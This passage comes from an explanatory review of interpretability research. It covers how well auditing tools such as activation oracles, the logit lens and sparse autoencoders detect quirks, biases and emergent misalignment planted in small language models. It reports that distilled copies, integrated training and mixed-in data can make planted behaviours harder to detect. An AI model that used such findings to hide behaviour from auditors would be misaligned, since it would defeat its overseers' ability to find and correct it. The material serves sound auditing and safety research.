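Sparse autoencoders, the tool behind the persona findings, performed worst. The team tried one on 12 Gemma models. With prompts unrelated to the quirks, only one model scored above the level expected from noise, and only slightly (0.062 against 0.057). All five submarine models scored above noise when the prompts were about military subjects, so an auditor would have needed to guess the subject first. The autoencoder had 16,384 latents and came from a single layer of a very small model, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's dictionary of 2.1 million latents.

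### The value of a reference model

All the main results come from comparing a quirky model with an earlier copy of it. Without that copy, oracles and the logit lens generally did worse, and the pattern across training methods changed. For the Italian food quirk, oracle scores varied widely across training methods when the oracles were given the difference between the two models, but were about the same when they were given only the quirky model.

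An outsider who audits a commercial model seldom has a reference model to compare it with. The developer has earlier versions, but successive versions of a commercial model differ in far more than one habit. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that current tools may be of limited use on real models. Their tests show poor results without a reference model, but applying that finding to large commercial models is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

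### Distilled copies are harder to read

The team also made 96 copies by *distillation*, in which a student model trains on answers written by a teacher model. They paired each OLMo teacher with Gemma students and each Gemma teacher with OLMo students, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits even from unrelated data, as the cat-loving model did.

Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models and 16.3% for their students, at matched strength of behaviour. The teacher's own training made a large difference:

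| Model | Success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Integrated models | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated models | 4.8% |

A distilled copy can therefore be at least as hard to interpret as an integrated model, and it takes much less compute to make. An integrated run took about four hours on four high-end processors, while fine-tuning a finished chatbot took about half an hour on one.

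Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the model separate from those of the quirk. A student model is not trained on that data, but learns the quirk from a teacher model's answers, which are otherwise written normally.

One of their own results doesn't fit this well. They also made students from teachers that had no special training and were only instructed to show the quirk. Those teachers had never seen the unnatural data either, yet oracles read their students comparatively easily. The comparison isn't clean, since the instructed teachers showed the quirk in up to 12.5% of unrelated answers, and some of their students inherited a little of this leakage. Still, the result means that distillation alone doesn't guarantee a hard test.

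### The disagreement over mixing in other data

If narrow data causes the trace, broader data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 40,000 documents about a false fact and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one web document for every ten about the false fact weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trained behaviour.

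Szablewski and colleagues always mixed in equal amounts and found no such rule. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made no real difference in four. Among the students, mixing lowered the oracles' success by 17.4 percentage points when the teacher had trained on conversations and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had trained on documents. The logit lens results leaned towards the expected result, as the submarine table shows.

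The most likely reason for the disagreement is that only the second team held the behaviour constant. In the first study, the models' belief in the false facts also weakened as the share of web text grew. It weakened most in Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace vanished soonest. Some of the apparent hiding may therefore have been weaker learning. But the Qwen and Gemma models kept more of their false beliefs while their traces still faded, so weaker learning can't fully explain the fading.

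A diluted model often needs more training to show the behaviour as strongly as an undiluted one. The OLMo cake model trained on mixed preference pairs saw about 6,750 examples of the quirk, against 2,688 for the unmixed one. The extra examples may have put back some of the trace that mixing removed. The two studies also used different tools. About 36% of the chat data that Szablewski's team mixed in were duplicates, which made the data less varied than intended. Neither result establishes what would happen in a larger model.

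Mixing ordinary chat into the training data can remove emergent misalignment. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on the harmful-advice datasets, mixed half and half with ordinary chat, and only one, a Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice, still showed broad misalignment. Their oracles could often name the subject of the training data, but the other five models had little broad misalignment left to find. In a similar experiment by Minder and colleagues, the misalignment and some of the trace survived the mixing.

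### When a model closer to its original is easier to read

Up to this point, the evidence suggests that realism makes a model harder to read. *How to Train Your Model Organism*, from October 2026, complicates that. Wang, Bau and Wallace argue that researchers usually check only whether the planted behaviour is there, and may not notice that training has damaged the rest of the model. They give the example of two cake models that show the quirk equally often. One answers ordinary questions normally, while the other repeats itself. They propose three groups of checks, each against the original model:

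- The behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and stay away when it isn't.
- The model should keep its abilities, which they measure with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which scores the quality of conversation.
- Its output should look natural. A judge shouldn't be able to tell its worked solutions to arithmetic problems from the original's, and the activation differences of Minder and colleagues shouldn't give away the planted behaviour.

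They applied these checks to 19 of the OLMo models from the Lottery and ran the logit lens on them again. The lens did better on models that had kept more of their abilities. Its success correlated with general knowledge (0.76), conversation quality (0.61) and natural-looking reasoning (0.58).

This seems to conflict with the results for the integrated models, which had the most realistic training and were mostly the hardest to read. But "realistic" can describe both how a behaviour got into a model and how well the model still works. The logit lens depends on activations that translate into sensible words, so damage to the model could make a planted behaviour hard to read regardless of how deeply it is embedded. Careless training can therefore make a tool look better than it is, by leaving an overfitted trace, or worse than it is, by damaging the model.

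The 0.76 correlation needs some caution because it comes from only 19 models that share three quirks. A single quirk that was easy to read and did little damage to the model's abilities could produce much of the correlation. A second experiment guards against this by comparing each model with another version of itself. Wang, Bau and Wallace took 80 of the small models from *Pando*, the study of hidden decision rules, and retrained each from the same starting point on the same rule, but using preference pairs. Where the retrained version had more knowledge and conversational ability than the original, the logit lens also recovered the rule better. Changes in the validation scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the lens's improvement. This comparison is better evidence, although the two versions differ in training method as well as in how much damage they suffered.

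A third experiment found no single pattern. The researchers planted three biases in Llama-3.1-8B: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treating young patients more aggressively, and giving Asian patients lower doses. They audited 163 versions that showed their bias reliably. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in versions with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in versions that conversed better (−0.40). Being close to the original model evidently affects what a tool shows, but these results aren't enough to predict whether it would show more or less of a new behaviour.

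Prompting could also reveal a lot in the same audits. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models did best where their written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). All three white-box tools tested helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it slightly worse at finding the age bias.

### A different recipe

Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so. In all six comparisons on the medical models, mixing made the written reasoning less natural. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the answers were bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% from the original Llama. The activation differences of the unmixed models also revealed little of the bias, so mixing had nothing to fix. That may be because these models were trained on bare answer choices, which contain little text to leave a trace.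 If so, the advice wouldn't apply to models trained on long documents.

They recommend preference pairs over ordinary fine-tuning, because the resulting models kept more of their medical knowledge. They also move the finished model part of the way back to the original. If W₀ is a weight before training and W₁ the same weight afterwards, the merged weight is

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

If training moved a weight from 2 to 3, merging with q = 0.8 sets it to 2.8. With a LoRA adapter, the merge only requires scaling the adapter by q. In one model with the age bias, q = 0.8 left the bias as frequent as before, while values of 0.6 and below weakened it too much. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's. The researchers point out that their checks are proxies for realism, so a model trained to pass them could still be unrealistic.

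### What one organism can support

Success on one model organism doesn't establish that an interpretability tool will work on others. The submarine models behave almost identically but differ twentyfold on the same measurement, so a tool that succeeds or fails on one model might have had the opposite result if that model had been trained with a different recipe. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a tool on several versions of each behaviour, matched in strength and including distilled copies.

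Some methods in the emergent misalignment work are more exposed to the overfitted trace than others. Suppose that narrow training adds the same vector t to every activation. Anyone who subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's will find t in the result. Nadaf's comparison of three advice models works this way, so a common style in the three datasets could account for part of their agreement. Soligo and colleagues compared two groups of answers from the same model, so there t cancels:

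(h_misaligned + t) − (h_aligned + t) = h_misaligned − h_aligned

The control models that Vetter and colleagues used also remove most of it.

Ablation can show what a misaligned model relies on, however unusual its training was. The contrast between adapter training and full fine-tuning on insecure code suggests that a model trained differently might rely on something else.

The Lottery can't show that tools would fail on a large model with a dangerous fault. Its quirks are harmless and its models have about a billion parameters, while the smallest open model for which Karvonen and colleagues built an oracle had 8 billion. Larger models may represent a behaviour more clearly, or their extra capacity may make it harder to find. The integrated training also changed only one late stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect a quirk planted earlier to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested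 this.
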